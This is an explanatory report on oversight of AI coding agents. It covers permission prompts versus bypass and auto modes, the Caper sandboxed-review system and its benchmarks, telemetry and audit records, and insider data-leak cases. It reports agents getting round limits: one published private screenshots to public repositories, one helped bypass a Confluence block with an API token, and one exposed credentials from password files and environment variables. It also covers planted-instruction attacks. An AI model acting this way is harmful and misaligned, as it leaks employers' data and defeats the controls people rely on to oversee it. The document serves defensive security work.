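Someone who reads every prompt carefully would still miss some harm, because a prompt shows the command and the harm can be inside the program that the command starts. If Nora's agent proposes to run the report script, the prompt looks the same whether the script only writes a report or also overwrites a customer table.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Caper. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, then runs the command in the container with network access off and records what it does. It summarizes the recording in a short report of the files changed, connections attempted and secrets read. A model compares that report with the user's task. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the command's output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the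 agent why.

The researchers tested it on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 development tasks that can go wrong through a planted instruction, an agent's mistake or a dangerous request. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in harm.

| Who approves the commands | SABER | YoloFS-Ext |
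| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Nobody | 19.7 | 71.6 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with substitute models | 14.8 | 62.7 |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 |

No other existing system did better than 14.8% on SABER or 35.3% on YoloFS-Ext. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a harmless twin with an identical request and command. Caper blocked only 1.0% of these twins, so it was not simply stricter than the other systems. Without the report, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of them because it could not distinguish a dangerous tool from a safe one.

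The auto mode row comes from the official Claude Code program running a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so it is not a fair measure of Anthropic's product. The researchers also designed Caper and built YoloFS-Ext themselves, and they ran each task only once. Caper can undo changes inside the container but cannot recall data that has left it, so it depends on the network staying off or passing through a controlled proxy. A malicious program could also detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until afterwards. Caper also assumes an honest user, because it judges effects against what the user asked for.

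The researchers did not test people on these commands. But a person at an ordinary prompt sees much the same text as the approvers that failed, and is no better able to tell what a script does without opening it. Even the most careful developer would have approved some of the commands that bypass mode lets through.

### What bypass mode costs now

Developers who already approve prompts by reflex therefore lose little oversight when they switch to bypass mode, even if their firm's policy counts every click as human approval. Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and about one in twenty after fifty prompts. The loss is greater for developers who read the prompts. Anthropic concedes that even auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who reviews every action carefully. The loss is greater still in Codex, where the bypass flag also removes the sandbox, whose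 protection doesn't depend on the user's attention.

How much protection developers lose by bypassing prompts also depends on the model when the threat is planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, and none succeeded in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. The attacks were new to every model, but their designers had tuned them against an older Claude model. The test had no group with human approval.

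Developers now give up more by using bypass mode because Anthropic has made auto mode the default. The change reached the first plans on August 14, 2026, and according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it now covers every plan, including Enterprise, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. In the spring, developers who launched in bypass mode usually skipped prompts that people were barely reading. Now they usually skip a reviewer that blocked 89% of the planted commands, so a rule against bypass mode is easier to justify.

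The change should also reduce the demand for bypass mode, since developers used it mainly to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping checks entirely. Anthropic's 25% figure predates the new default, so it cannot show whether bypass use has fallen.

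Some bypassing will surely continue. A developer whose personal settings already select bypass mode keeps it unless she accepts an offer to switch, and the launch flag still works. An administrator who turns auto mode off out of caution brings back the prompts and developers' old reason to avoid them, so that firm should block bypass mode at the same time. Other developers will leave auto mode because it refused something they wanted. Leaving after a refusal is a more useful signal than starting a session in bypass mode. If Nora switches out of auto mode minutes after the reviewer has refused an upload, an analyst has good reason to ask her about it.

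## What agent telemetry records, and what is lost without it

An analyst can ask Nora why she left auto mode only if a record shows that she did. Coding agents produce four kinds of record, and people tend to call all of them telemetry. Turning one off usually doesn't stop the others, so an investigator needs to know which one is missing.

### The four records

The table compares them for Claude Code on an Enterprise plan. Most of the details come from Anthropic's *Data usage* and *Retrieve session transcripts*.

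| Record | Who receives it | Who can turn it off or alter it | How long it lasts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Vendor telemetry | Anthropic, and the error-tracking company Sentry | The user or an administrator can turn it off | Anthropic gives no separate period |
| Organisation export | The employer's log store | An administrator can turn it off, and so can the user unless managed settings prevent it | As long as the employer keeps it |
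| Session transcript on the laptop | Nobody, since it stays in the user's home folder | The user can edit or delete it | 30 days by default |
| Provider log | Anthropic, which lets the employer's reviewers retrieve it | The employer can turn it off | Six years by default |

Vendor telemetry would barely help an investigator. Anthropic says that it contains no code or file paths, and the employer doesn't receive it.

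The organisation export is more useful because Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default, so wiping Nora's laptop would not remove those already sent. But the export is off until someone configures it, and Claude Code runs on her laptop.

Claude Code deletes old transcripts only while it is running, so a laptop that nobody uses keeps them past the 30 days. An investigator who takes custody of Nora's laptop should copy the files before anyone opens Claude Code. Administrators can set the retention period centrally, and after each clean-up Claude Code exports an event with the period it applied and the number of transcripts it deleted. Exported tool events also share identifiers with transcript entries, so an analyst can check whether entries are missing from the file. Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so this check is better suited to a single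 laptop than to automatic use across a company.

The provider log exists because the harness sends the conversation to the model through Anthropic's servers at each step. Enterprise customers can retrieve that log through the Compliance API, an interface for legal and security reviews. For the upload at 14:10, the API would return Nora's request, the command and whatever the command printed. It would not show what a script did after it started, or anything Nora typed in another window, because neither reaches Anthropic. By default, the API cuts each tool input and result to 10,000 bytes, although a reviewer can raise the limit to about a megabyte. It doesn't mask passwords or personal data, so the employer should tightly restrict who can use it.

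Nora cannot edit the provider log, but it doesn't cover every session. Anthropic captures sessions on users' machines only while the employer has the Compliance API switched on, and Anthropic's *Visibility* says nobody can fill in the gaps later. The log also leaves out sessions that use a Console API key or run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A firm on one of those platforms has only its own export and whatever logs the platform offers.

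Some firms also arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store their sessions, so there is no provider log of them. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the arrangement does not cover a developer who signs in with a personal account. Anthropic may keep personal-account data for up to five years if the user allows it for model training, but the employer cannot retrieve it. Requiring developers to sign in with the company's account prevents this.

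### Why people turn vendor telemetry off

Turning off vendor telemetry is an ordinary privacy choice. A firm may not want usage data about its staff to leave the company, or may have promised customers to minimize outgoing connections. An individual developer may prefer not to send the data. Anthropic documents how to opt out, and leaves this telemetry off by default when Claude Code runs through Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry. Feedback reports have a separate opt-out, which firms have a stronger reason to use because a report sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code.

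Microsoft also treats turning off telemetry as routine. Its *Manage telemetry in enterprise environments* explains how administrators can turn off product telemetry for VS Code, its code editor, across a whole company. The main drawback it mentions is that some new features may arrive later, because the setting also turns off Microsoft's feature experiments.

None of this stops the organisation export, although turning off error reporting removes one event from it, for internal errors, which contains only the type of error and a code. Anthropic describes its own operational telemetry as separate from the export and labels the two differently in Claude Code's debug log. A firm that blocks all non-essential traffic to Anthropic can still have Claude Code send user-satisfaction ratings to the firm's own log store. Microsoft tells administrators that the VS Code setting does not replace configuring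 the agent export.

An analyst who finds vendor telemetry turned off on Nora's laptop has therefore learned almost nothing about her. A missing organisation export is worth asking about, but it can have an innocent cause. For example, if the script that supplies the export's login details fails, the firm receives nothing from that session until the script works again.

### What the events contain

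Claude Code gives each user request an identifier and attaches it to the events that follow. An analyst can start from one tool call and find the request behind it, along with everything else the agent did in response. But Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns it starts on its own, so a prompt event alone doesn't prove that the user typed anything.

These events matter most for security:

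- **Tool decisions** record whether a call went ahead and the source of the decision, which can also be a hook (a script that checks the agent's actions). Since version 2.1.301 they also record the permission mode and, where the automated reviewer decided the call, its verdict.
- **Tool results** record whether the call succeeded, how long it took and how much data went in and came back. A refused call has a decision but no result.
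- **Permission-mode changes** usually record the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut, along with the two modes. This event would show Nora leaving auto mode after a refusal.
- **Logins and logouts** record the method and whether it succeeded.
- **Connections to MCP servers**, the outside services that supply tools to the agent, record each connection, disconnection and failure. They leave out the server's name unless the administrator asks for tool details.

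Separate events record newly installed plugins and the hooks in force at the start of a session.

If Nora signs in with her company account, each event contains her email address, her account and organisation identifiers, and a session identifier. Anthropic notes that if she uses an API key or connects through Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, the only identifiers are the session identifier and a random one for the installation. The employer can then see what an agent did but not who was using it. An administrator can fix this by adding each user's name through managed settings. A company gateway that signs developers in with their work identity also fixes it.

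The events also don't include the machine's name, so an analyst would have to use Nora's account and the time to match them to a network sensor's record of her laptop. That is harder if she uses two computers, or if a thief is running Claude Code elsewhere with her login. Administrators can add the machine's name in the managed settings file on each computer, which is a small job and makes the match much more reliable.

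### Seeing that a session began in bypass mode

When a session starts in bypass mode, Claude Code logs no mode change. The count it exports at the start shows whether the session is new or resumed, but not its permission mode. Since version 2.1.301, however, each tool decision includes the mode in force when the harness checked the call, so the telemetry shows the mode from the first tool call. A session with no tool calls would not show its mode, but its agent would not have taken any actions.

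Older versions of Claude Code lack the mode field, so an administrator has only the laptop's record of launch commands. A firm can use managed settings to require a minimum version, and older versions then won't start. This is a practical way to get the mode field from every laptop.

A new version can also remove telemetry. Anthropic added a separate "safety event" to the export, with fields for the rule or check behind a decision, then withdrew it in version 2.1.312. A firm whose reports relied on that event would see the numbers fall to zero without any change in its developers' behaviour.

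### One command, with and without detail

Turning on the export does not by itself record what people asked for or which commands ran. Suppose Nora, in bypass mode, asks her agent to copy the customer file to a private storage account named "nora-private" on her laptop. The agent uses rclone, a common program for copying files to cloud storage. The values below are invented, but Anthropic documents the fields.

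| Field | Default redaction | Prompt text and tool details on |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| User | Nora's work email address | Same |
| Length of the request | 35 characters | Same |
| Text of the request | Redacted | "Copy customers.csv to nora-private." |
| Tool | Bash (the shell) | Same |
| Decision | Accepted, source "config" | Same |
| Permission mode | Bypass | Same |
| Command | Missing | `rclone copy customers.csv nora-private:` |
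| Outcome | Succeeded after 9.4 seconds | Same |
| Contents of the file | Missing | Missing |

With default redaction, an investigator can see that Nora sent a short request and that her agent then ran a shell command for nine seconds. Her honest request to repair the nightly report was 78 characters long, and each command the agent ran for it would leave a similar record. The default events would help show that she was working at 14:10 and that nobody approved the command, but they would not show what she asked for or what left the laptop.

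Two settings add most of the missing detail. One records the text of prompts and, unless the administrator opts out, the model's replies. The other records tool details, including shell commands, file paths, web addresses and MCP server names. Claude Code shortens some long arguments but exports shell commands in full. Other settings record tool output or the entire exchange with the model.

These options are off by default for good reason, since commands can contain passwords and prompts can contain customer records. Anthropic warns that tool details can contain the same sensitive material as the session itself, and advises turning the options on only if the firm has approved its log store for such data. A firm that logs everything makes a second copy of the data it is trying to protect, and the people who run the log store may be insiders too.

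Recording prompts and tool details, but letting few people read them, seems a sensible compromise for most employers. To tell theft from an agent's mistake, an investigator needs both the instruction in the prompt and the transfer in the tool details. Full tool output adds much more sensitive data and is needed less often, particularly if the provider log already has it.

### Codex and Copilot

Codex can export a similar stream. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's blog post rather than official documentation, reports that each event includes a conversation identifier, the OpenAI account identifier and the authentication method. The authentication method would help an analyst spot sessions that did not use the company login. As with Claude Code, a separate setting controls whether prompt text is included, and OpenAI turns it on in its internal configuration.

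Codex's telemetry export is more useful than Claude Code's for investigating uploads because it records connections that its network proxy allows or denies. Claude Code briefly had a safety event that counted the connections its sandbox proxy refused, but current versions no longer send it. A firm using Claude Code therefore depends more on its own network logs.

OpenAI also keeps a provider log, which Enterprise and Edu customers can access through its Compliance Platform. OpenAI requires its own staff to sign in through ChatGPT and ties their Codex sessions to the company workspace, which makes the sessions available in that log. Claude Code needs the same remedy for personal accounts.

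GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* describes one set of managed controls for Copilot's editor extension and command-line agent. Administrators choose where the export goes, whether it includes prompts, responses and tool content, and whether developers may change that choice. The managed value overrides developers' own settings. Claude Code's managed settings can also fix the destination, but it has separate switches for content, so administrators should check each one.

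### Desktop agents

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent from Anthropic that can read an employee's files, run commands and use the web with the employee's logged-in browser. In July 2026, Borah wrote in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* that Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports excluded Cowork activity on every plan. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the article as a guest post by Borah, who works for Akto, a company that sells security for AI agents.

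That claim is now out of date for the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces coverage of Cowork on desktop, web and mobile, in beta for Enterprise customers. Reviewers get prompts, responses and tool activity in a single session record, with a verified user identity. Anthropic describes its audit logs, by contrast, as records of who did what and when, without prompts or replies, so they would not show what an agent had done even if they covered Cowork completely.

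Session transcripts require an Enterprise plan, so a firm on the Team plan has only Cowork's organisation export. Anthropic keeps captured Cowork sessions for at most 30 days in organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. These organisations should copy the transcripts into their own archive before they expire.

Cowork's export also leaves out content by default. In current versions of the desktop app, Anthropic sends only metadata unless the employer sets a policy on each device, but some older versions sent prompts and tool inputs without one. A firm that began exporting early may therefore hold prompt text it never meant to collect. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, sessions started on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata regardless of the policy, but Enterprise reviewers can retrieve their transcripts through the Compliance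 API. Analysts can match the exported metadata to the transcripts by a shared account identifier, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*.

Administrators can also easily mistake one product's settings for another's. The Cowork export form in Anthropic's admin console does not apply to Claude Code, either in the terminal or in the desktop app's Code tab. Claude Code needs its own managed settings. The Compliance API does not cover Claude Code's web version, but administrators can configure an export for those sessions too.

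Anthropic recommends the Compliance API as the main record of content and calls the OpenTelemetry export optional. That is reasonable for legal discovery but too lax for insider investigations, because the export records who or what allowed each action, in which permission mode and in which folders. A conversation transcript is a poor substitute for those records.

### What each missing record costs

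The table applies this to the upload of the customer file.

| Missing record or field | What the investigator can no longer establish from it | Remedy |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Vendor telemetry | Nothing that bears on the upload | None needed |
| Organisation export | Whether a person, a setting or the reviewer allowed the upload, and in which mode | Lock the export in managed settings, and use the provider log for the request and command |
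| Prompt text in the export | Whether Nora asked for the upload | Turn on prompt logging, or retrieve the provider log |
| Tool details in the export | Which file the command copied, and where to | Turn on tool details, or retrieve the provider log |
| User identity | Who was running the session | Require the company login, or add user names through managed settings |
| Machine name | Which computer ran the session | Add the name to each machine's managed settings |
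| Transcript on the laptop | The fullest local account, and a check on the other records | Copy it early, and use the provider log if it is gone |
| Provider log | What Nora asked and what the agent returned, in a copy she cannot edit | Keep the Compliance API on and require the company login |
| All the agent records | Who or what started the transfer, and why | Use network records to contain the loss, and restore the agent records for next time |

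## How data can leave without a usable record

Permission prompts and the organisation export can each be on or off, and an investigator's position differs greatly across the four combinations. The table shows Nora's upload of the customer file under each one. It assumes that she uses Claude Code with her company login and that turning prompts off means bypass mode. It also assumes that the export, when on, includes prompt text and tool details, and that the firm has no provider log.

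| Prompts | Export | Who decided on the upload | What the record contains | What an investigator can establish |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| On | On | Whoever answered the prompt in Nora's session | Her request, the command and the approval, in the firm's log store | What she asked for, what ran, and that someone in her session approved it |
| Off | On | The agent, following her request or something it had read | Her request, the command and the bypass mode, in the firm's log store | What she asked for and what ran, but not whether she saw the command first |
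| On | Off | Whoever answered the prompt in Nora's session | A transcript on her laptop | Only what the laptop still holds, which she could have edited |
| Off | Off | The agent, following her request or something it had read | A transcript on her laptop | The same, with no approval to look for |

Firms are most likely to misjudge the two middle rows. A firm that forbids bypass mode but lets developers turn off the export has a person approving each command but no reliable proof of the approvals. A firm that tolerates bypass mode but locks the export can read Nora's request and the command in its own store. The second firm is better able to investigate her, but it is more exposed to planted instructions.

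With the export off, permission prompts add little evidence because Nora's answers never leave her laptop. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" in Claude Code saves the exact command to a settings file in the project folder. An investigator who has the laptop might find the command there even after Nora has deleted the transcript, but Nora can edit that file too.

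The provider log is the main remedy for the last two rows. For bypass mode with the export on, the main remedy is an ask rule for actions that send data out.

### Instructions sent from a phone

All four rows assume that the user's request passes through the laptop. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* describes two simulations from mid-2026 in which testers instead gave their instructions on a phone, using Dispatch, a feature that relays messages to the Claude Cowork agent on the user's computer. DTEX sells software for monitoring insiders, and its first recommendation is to deploy that software.

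The first simulation involved sales records in Salesforce, a customer database. Claude worked in the browser under the user's existing login, had Salesforce's own AI agent summarise the deals at risk, and pasted the summary into a draft Outlook email. This took 24 minutes. DTEX's sensors on the computer could not capture the instructions on the phone, but they did capture the messages that the agent sent to Anthropic as it looked for buttons and input fields. These messages contained its steps and aims almost word for word, so an investigator could have worked out much of the request from them.

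In the second simulation, which took 10 minutes, the agent archived selected files and transferred the archive through the Cowork app. The sensors recorded the new archive and its transfer to Anthropic's servers, but did not directly show which files the agent had read. Windows attributed the archive to one of its own core processes instead of to Cowork. The record therefore did not identify what was in the archive or who had asked for it. Whether the transfer would count as exfiltration depends on whose Claude account received the archive, which is another reason to require the company login.

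Neither simulation needed a software flaw. According to CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat*, the testers used simple, single-message prompts. Alex Desmond of DTEX told CyberScoop that the same kind of preparation took "a couple of hours" six months earlier, but the advisory contains no earlier timings for comparison. The advisory also claims that agents directed from a phone can find, collect and send out data and cover their tracks in under half an hour. The two simulations support only part of that claim, because the email stayed a draft and DTEX describes no attempt at concealment in either test.

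Messages sent from a phone are sometimes visible on the computer. *DTEX warns Telegram & WhatsApp AI agents risk exfiltration* (Salivio, 2026) reports on an earlier DTEX advisory about agents that people install themselves and instruct through messaging apps. With one of them, OpenClaw, the text of the instruction could appear in the details that the computer records when a program starts. For Cowork, employers on the Enterprise plan can look for the phone's side of the conversation in the Compliance API. DTEX's advice to ask whether each Claude user needs Dispatch is also sensible.

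### Leaks that nobody seems to have intended

DTEX's testers were playing malicious insiders, but TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports two cases from real workplaces, which the security company NordLayer described in November 2026. NordLayer observed both with AI Scout, a product it sells for monitoring employees' use of AI, so it also has a commercial interest. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* covers the product's launch.

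In the first case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal HR system and the login for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service. Later, working in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved every environment variable on the computer (the settings that programs read when they start) and exposed more credentials. It then acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the exposed credentials.

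Permission prompts would probably not have prevented most of this. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, reading a project file doesn't trigger a prompt. An export with tool details would have listed the file's path ten times without its contents, and ten reads of a configuration file look like ordinary work. Such a record is useful only to someone who already knows what is in the file. The remedy is to keep production passwords in a vault, so that the file contains only the token the assistant needs.

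Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer attributes such incidents partly to agents not retaining rules between sessions. In this case, though, a rule in the project's written instructions did persist, and it seems to have kept sending the assistant back to the file. A written rule is easier to fix than a model's memory. The damage also depends on the AI service. If the firm had a confidentiality agreement with its provider, the passwords were exposed to the provider but not to the public.

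In the second case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the official connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether creating an API token, a key that lets a program log in, would give another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. According to TechRadar, the employee may only have wanted convenience.

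The block evidently applied to the connection, not the pages. The new route would probably look like normal access by an authorised user in Confluence's log. The evidence that the employee knew of the restriction and looked for a way round it is in the conversation with the assistant. A firm that wants the restriction to hold should set it on the pages and control who can create tokens. It should also offer an approved route for people who need the material.

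Sometimes an agent finds a workaround on its own. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* covers research by Glow, an endpoint security firm. Developers often attach screenshots to a proposed code change, but agents using GitHub's command line cannot attach them in a private repository. Some agents put the images in a public repository and linked to them instead. The images included unreleased features, client information and financial data.

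In 93% of cases the public repository was under the developer's own username rather than the company's GitHub account. The company's log of its own account would therefore be the wrong place to look, and an investigator who found the images would see an employee's name on them. In reasoning that Glow published, one agent explained that reviewers could not see images from a private repository. An employer with the session transcript could have cleared that developer quickly. Limiting which accounts work machines can publish to would have prevented most of these leaks.

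Agents may also increase ordinary carelessness with secrets such as passwords and keys. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets, found nearly 29 million exposed in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, up 34% in a year, according to OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). The security vendor Endor Labs reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5%. People who publish agent-written code may be less experienced or more hurried than other developers, so the agent may not account for the whole gap.

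Approving a command in Claude Code can leak a password, because the tool saves approved commands in a settings file, including any passwords typed into them. Cybernews reports that Apiiro, an application security company, found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files. In about half of the repositories where Apiiro found real secrets, Claude had co-written the commit that changed the file. Firms should keep the file out of shared code and replace any credential that has appeared in it.

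### What has reached the courts

The most detailed public accusation that an insider used coding agents to take data came in November 2026, when Cubist Systematic Strategies, the quantitative trading arm of the investment firm Point72, sued former research analyst Xin Jin in a Connecticut state court. According to Sina Finance's summary of the complaint, *Point72起诉被解雇的量化分析师 指控其利用AI窃取代码* (2026), Cubist alleges that Jin used his workplace access to Claude and Codex to view proprietary research and source code, and moved it to personal devices. It also alleges that he tried to take confidential information and very likely succeeded.

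According to *Point72 hired this quant on $400k. He says it’s withholding $30m+* (Butcher, 2026), Cubist counted 4,117 queries in 2,416 Claude Code and Codex sessions between 28 February and 31 May 2026, nearly half of them at weekends or outside normal working hours. Cubist says more than 60 prompts, on eight days, were meant to catalogue and extract a colleague's research. It also says Jin had Claude Code turn the material into "textbook-style chapters", with an eighteen-month study plan for recreating the work.

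Jin denies all of it in an affidavit, which Butcher (2026) reports in *The cautionary tale of the hedge fund quant and the $30m*. Jin says that his job was to read, review and improve the team's code, and that AI agents wrote many of the 4,117 queries. He says that if he repeatedly deleted prompt history and output folders, it was to clear out hallucinations and useless answers.

Cubist's own figures give some support to the point about agents. They work out to about 26 sessions a day for three months, with fewer than two queries in each, which looks more like software launching sessions than a person opening them. But the same pattern would appear if someone had told an agent to work through a colleague's research in bulk, so it doesn't clear Jin. Butcher notes that it is unclear whether Jin or sub-agents working for him issued the prompts that Cubist singles out.

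Cubist says it monitors employees' prompts and the outputs, so missing telemetry is not the main problem here. Its log apparently does not establish which requests a person typed, and neither would the prompt events in Claude Code's export. Logs that tie each sub-agent's request to the human request behind it would narrow the dispute. A copy that the employee can't reach also makes the deletions matter less, whatever the reason for them.

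The monitoring does not seem to have prevented anything. Cubist dismissed Jin on 18 September, more than three months after the last query it counted and two days after he said he was joining a rival. Both sides have money at stake, as Jin says Cubist is withholding more than $30 million in investments and pay. Cubist says Jin refused to let it inspect the devices, while Jin says specialists have already copied every relevant device and account in a process that Cubist took part in. Hedgeweek's *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft dispute* reported on 12 November that the court had yet to decide between them.

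AI played a smaller role in other recent cases. According to Varona's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* (2026), the members-only hospitality platform Dorsia alleges that a former senior engineer planned a move to a rival on a company-paid Claude account and ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information. As Varona describes it, Claude gave advice but did not move any data. Dupont's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* (2026) reports that an advisory firm accuses a former employee of recording client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app. CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026) covers a case that ended in a conviction, over the deletion of US federal databases after a hosting company dismissed twin brothers. That case concerned destroyed data, and the AI advised on hiding the deletion.

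In these cases, employers used AI conversations as evidence, and lawyers expect this to become more common, but none of the cases includes a court finding that an insider took data with a coding agent. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* advises that parties to trade-secret cases may demand prompt histories and outputs, which can help show what someone disclosed, to whom and with what intent. A firm that expects a dispute should therefore preserve those records before its deletion schedule removes them.

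### What an agent adds to an insider's access

One objection to this concern is that insiders with access could always copy files, and a coding agent was not the means of copying in any of the following three cases. X accuses a former head of infrastructure optimisation of downloading 6 million lines of source code to USB drives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025). Apple's suit against a former iPhone engineer involves a laptop he never returned and a bug that left him with access to internal file servers, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. A jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft over more than 2,000 confidential documents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case*.

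Agents may save insiders time and skill, but DTEX did not time a person doing its two tasks. A practised employee could probably summarise some sales records in an email in less than 24 minutes. Ding allegedly copied material by hand for about a year, according to the security company Field Effect, while DTEX's agent needed 10 minutes. Comparing the two overstates the agent's advantage, because Ding took far more material and may have gone slowly on purpose. Copying a folder to a USB drive also takes minutes.

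An agent more plausibly saves an insider time in understanding what to take. Cubist alleges, in part, that Claude Code turned a colleague's research into something Jin could study and rebuild. If so, the valuable material was a new explanation of the research, which a tool that scans outgoing data for copies of known files would probably miss. People could always write notes on a colleague's code, but that takes longer, and they have to understand the code first. Employers can limit this risk by giving each person, and so each person's agent, access only to the research they need, though Jin's defence shows how broad that need can be.

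An agent's traffic also resembles approved use, though this problem is older than agents. According to an analysis of the Ding case on the legal site Mondaq, conduct like his, with routine credentials and approved tools such as cloud storage, can go on for months without setting off an alarm. Agents make the problem somewhat worse. In DTEX's second simulation, the archive went to the same company that handles all of Cowork's ordinary traffic, so a rule against unfamiliar destinations would not have stopped it. Downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, may also not stand out if the employee often works on local copies, according to CyberScoop.

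The third reply, doubt over whether a person or an agent acted, is the strongest. Someone who copies code to USB drives can dispute the motive but can hardly blame the copying on software. Jin can say that agents wrote many of the queries, and he may be right. DTEX notes that the chain of programs on the computer often shows which actions the agent took, but this doesn't establish what the user asked it to do.

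The objection also applies only to people who mean to take something. The engineer whose assistant read the password file and the developers whose agents published screenshots had no such plan, and most of them would probably have leaked nothing without an agent. An agent mainly gives a determined thief convenience and an excuse, but it gives a careless employee new ways to lose data.

This doubt can harm honest employees as well as protect dishonest ones. Suppose Nora's firm finds its internal screenshots in a public repository under her username. She may have put them there, or her agent may have done it to get round GitHub's limits. CyberScoop warns that a firm that doesn't log and audit prompts may be unable to tell how such a leak happened. In that case, neither Nora nor the firm could prove whether she or the agent posted the screenshots.

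## Enforcing settings centrally, and where enforcement ends

Logged prompts could show who posted those screenshots, but not if Nora had switched the export off. A written rule against switching it off works only if every developer follows it. Managed settings are more reliable because an administrator sets them, and Claude Code, Codex and Copilot all give them priority over a developer's own settings. They work well on laptops and accounts the firm controls. The vendors say the settings may never take effect elsewhere, so the firm needs limits outside the agent in those cases.

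### Where a policy comes from

An administrator can deliver a policy from the vendor's server, through device management (MDM), or in a protected file. With server delivery, the administrator edits the policy online and each developer's tool downloads it. MDM, the software IT departments use to configure company laptops, writes the policy into operating-system settings that ordinary users cannot change. The protected file sits in a system folder that only someone with administrator rights on the machine can edit.

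Server delivery is the quickest to set up and reaches laptops that the IT department doesn't manage. But Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes device delivery as more secure, since the operating system can protect the policy from the user.

Many firms will need both device policies and admin console settings, because some sessions read only one of them. Claude Code on the web runs on Anthropic's machines, which can't access the policy on Nora's laptop. Cowork sessions on her laptop read the device's policy but not the Claude Code settings in Anthropic's admin console. Cowork sessions in Anthropic's cloud read neither, so the firm has to rely on the Compliance API's record of what happened in them.

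In Claude Code, no personal setting, project file or launch option can loosen a managed restriction. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* adds that a developer's own value sometimes still applies, but only if it is stricter than the managed one.

When a firm has more than one managed source, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one, with the server's policy first, then the device-management policy, then the file. It ignores all but a few settings in the lower-ranked sources. Suppose Nora's firm has banned bypass mode through device management, and a colleague later uses the console to set a default model for everyone. The console policy now ranks first and contains no ban, so bypass mode evidently becomes available again. Claude Code shows no warning, although its `/status` command names the source it skipped. The firm can repeat the ban in the console. Since version 2.1.242, it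 can also set Claude Code to merge its managed sources, in which case the strictest value of the ban applies.

For managed settings, Copilot ranks device management first, then the server, then the file. According to GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026), the highest-ranked source overrides the others entirely. GitHub's current reference makes exceptions for bans on bypass mode and for deny rules, which apply whichever source they come from. Copilot still takes all telemetry settings from the highest-ranked source that has any.

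According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex checks for policies in OpenAI's cloud first, then in macOS device management, then in a system file. It combines them field by field, so a ban in the file still applies if the cloud policy doesn't set that field. If a developer belongs to several groups with their own cloud policies, Codex applies only the first match and doesn't fill its gaps from the others, so each group's policy has to be complete.

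### A policy for Nora's firm

The two main settings in Claude Code are `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, which forbids bypass mode, and the one that fixes the address the organisation export goes to. Nora's firm would want a few more. The table describes a policy that her administrator could deliver both from the console and through device management.

| Setting | What changes for Nora |
| :--- | :--- |
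| Disable bypass mode | The launch flag no longer gives her bypass mode. Auto mode and its reviewer remain available. |
| Honour only managed permission rules | Approvals she saved earlier, such as one for every Python command, stop working. |
| Deny reads of the project's password files | Claude Code's file tools refuse to open them, and the sandbox applies the same limit to commands. |
| Ask before publishing to the shared repository | She gets a prompt at that step, even in auto mode. |
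| Turn on the sandbox, allow no retries outside it, and permit only listed web domains | Her agent's commands can reach the code host and the package sites. Other connections fail without a prompt. |
| Send the export to the firm's log store, with prompt text and tool details | Her own settings can't redirect it or switch it off. |
| Accept logins only from the firm's organisation | She can't sign in to Claude Code with a personal account. |
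| Require version 2.1.301 or later | An older copy won't start, so every tool decision in the log includes the permission mode. |
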